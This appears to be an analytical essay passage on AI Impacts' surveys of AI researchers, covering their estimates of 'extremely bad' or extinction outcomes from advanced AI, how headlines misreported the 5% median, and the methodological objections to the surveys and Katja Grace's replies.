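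The 2022 survey is the closest match to the 2016 one. AI Impacts used the same wording and contacted a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 it contacted authors from six venues. However, Grace and colleagues report in the final journal version of their paper, from October 2025, that people who had published at the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

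The bigger differences in 2023 may be in who reached the outcome question and what they had seen before it. In both 2016 and 2022, about a quarter of those who started the survey never answered it. In 2023 the question came early, respondents couldn't skip it, and 97% answered. The 2023 answers are therefore the least likely to be skewed by sceptics quitting partway.

Half of the 2023 respondents had also just rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, including deepfakes, worsening inequality and authoritarian control. This could have made them more pessimistic, or it could have drawn their attention from extinction to more ordinary harms, which would fit the lower mean for "extremely bad". AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check for either effect by comparing the two halves.

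### Optimists who see a serious risk

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and was the largest of AI researchers up to then, as far as Grace and colleagues knew. In the abstract of their January 2024 preprint, they classed 68.3% of respondents as net optimists, meaning they gave good outcomes more total probability than bad ones. Yet 48% of the net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

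Net optimists made up 68.3% of respondents, and 48% of them put "extremely bad" at 5% or more, which is about 33% of all respondents. Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, most of the researchers who saw the risk that made the headlines in 2024 expected HLMI to turn out well.

### Asking about extinction directly

In 2023 AI Impacts repeated its two direct questions from 2022 about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. One was about AI causing this in general, and the other was about a failure to control AI causing it. A third version added a 100-year limit. Each respondent got one of the three versions, along with the outcome question.

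| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

As in 2022, failure to control AI got the higher median, although it is the narrower case. AI Impacts had suggested that this was due either to chance or to a more specific story sounding more likely. Chance was plausible when only about 150 people had answered each version, but it is less plausible now that the same thing has happened with samples more than four times as large, so the second explanation looks better.

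The medians also make the two sets of answers look further apart than they are. For AI in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and for failure to control it, 51% did. That four-point difference doubled the median from 5% to 10% because it moved the middle answer from one popular round number to the next. The median for "extremely good" may have changed between 2019 and 2022 for a similar reason.

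Grace and colleagues say that the direct questions got answers close to those for "extremely bad". This is true of most of the medians, but the means are 14% to 19% for the direct questions and 9% for the outcome question. The answers could legitimately differ because the direct questions cover disasters caused by AI weaker than HLMI, and because some people may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. But the most likely reason is that researchers give disaster a higher probability when they aren't also asked about good outcomes. The outcome question had them divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, while the direct questions mentioned only a catastrophe.

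AI Impacts wrote three questions to learn more about what researchers feared at the bad end of the scale. It wrote no such questions about the good end, so the meaning of "extremely good" is still unclear.

### How extinction reached the headlines

The emphasis began to shift toward bad outcomes before the 2023 survey. Grace lists sixteen articles, papers and official documents that cite the 2022 survey, and fifteen are from 2023, though the results came out in August 2022. One is David Wallace-Wells's column in *The New York Times*, "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". AI Impacts had already emphasized bad outcomes in its own four-point summary of the 2022 results, which gives the 5% median for "extremely bad" as its second point and includes no figure for good outcomes.

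AI Impacts then led its January 2024 press release with the 5%, but its 4 January blog post about six interesting results began with the earlier dates for human-level AI. The preprint's abstract includes the 68.3% for net optimists but not the 5% median, so reporters who put the 5% in their headlines must have found it elsewhere, probably in the press release. In 2017, when the paper's abstract was the easiest source, most reporters wrote about dates and jobs.

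Grace lists nine headlines about the 2023 survey. Five include the 5% figure, from *New Scientist*, Semafor, Gizmodo, *Business Insider* and *Nature Briefing*. The *Independent*'s headline mentions a chance of extinction but gives no number. The *TIME* and VentureBeat headlines are about timelines, and Vox wrote that thousands of AI experts "are torn about what they've created".

All five titles that cite the 5% figure apply it to extinction or to AI wiping out humanity, although the survey has no figure for extinction alone. The *Nature Briefing* title, "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity", also doesn't say that the figure is an opinion. *Business Insider* wrote that a study "has found" the figure, as if the researchers had measured the risk.

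*Business Insider* was also the only one of the five to write "only a 5% chance", the usual phrasing in 2017. Grace, by contrast, sees the number as evidence against a common assumption. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods that she published on 31 October 2025, she writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about it destroying humanity. The public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if that were true, but she argues that the survey answers show it isn't.

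Vox's title, which uses the word "torn", is the only one of the nine that allows for good outcomes. The word fits the survey, in which 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The title is still flawed because respondents were judging machines that nobody had created yet.

Writers who left the 5% out of their headlines made mistakes too. VentureBeat described researchers as "increasingly concerned", but the share giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance had fallen from 48% to 38% since the previous survey. TIME wrote in its 2024 profile *Katja Grace* that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but only 70% wanted society to prioritise it more, while 22% were content with the current level and 8% wanted less.

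The most exaggerated title on Grace's page is "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", from *The Times* in 2025. The newspaper may have meant other experts, but the typical respondent to these surveys did not predict extinction.

### Objections to the surveys

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and critics suspect that worried people were more willing to take part. Grace replies in the FAQ that the rate is normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% would be expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out a skewed sample.

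Her better argument rests on AI Impacts' question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had the same 5% median on the direct extinction questions as the whole sample, and they seem unlikely to have joined a survey to spread alarm. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, because people who had thought about the issue a lot had a median of 9%, and extra participation from them would raise the mean.

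Grace and colleagues also say that seniority had little effect on the answers. That is broadly right when seniority is measured by citations. But among people with at least 20 years in their field, only 48% gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents, so this group's median must have been below 5%.

Another complaint is that unconcerned researchers may have dropped out once they saw questions about extinction. Grace answers this convincingly for 2023, when 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. She adds that the other surveys were "very similar", but only 73% finished in 2022, so the same argument doesn't work for that year, which had the highest mean for "extremely bad".

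Some critics think the bias is in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But researchers who are optimistic about what AI will be able to do aren't necessarily optimistic about whether it will be good for people, and expecting rapid progress could easily make them more worried.

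The framing of the questions is a more serious problem. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), describes a 2023 study in which a change of wording altered the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The median was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The respondents were college graduates, and AI researchers may be more used to small probabilities.

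Grace had raised a similar doubt in 2017, wondering whether people were misusing small probabilities, but she argues against it in the FAQ. Someone who really means 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, she writes, and "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%". Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which can't be a clumsy way of writing a probability near zero. The second point is strong, but the first is weaker because the graduates in the 2023 study gave 5% and then a minute figure when the format changed, and nobody knows which answer was closer to what they believed.

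The objection about funding is the easiest to overstate. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research, and both also pay for work on reducing AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes on paying respondents $50 each, which reduces bias. This is a good answer to the charge that her team distorted the results. Funders may still influence which questions a survey includes by supporting people who already want to ask about extinction.

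Grace also concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, that there is some evidence the share is low, and that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead. No question in the FAQ concerns the good outcomes, presumably because critics hadn't challenged them.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, and in October that they were "coming soon", but they still appear unpublished in December 2026. The latest available answers to the five-part question are therefore from October 2023.

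Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab survey that asked a simpler question about good and bad outcomes. It asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The combined 72% who were optimistic is close to the 68% of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast concerns the size of AI's impact, not whether the impact will be good.

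The most recent survey of researchers to reach the press is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to show whether researchers changed their minds. Sandle's emphasis has changed since 2017, when he cited the 5% to reassure readers of the same site.
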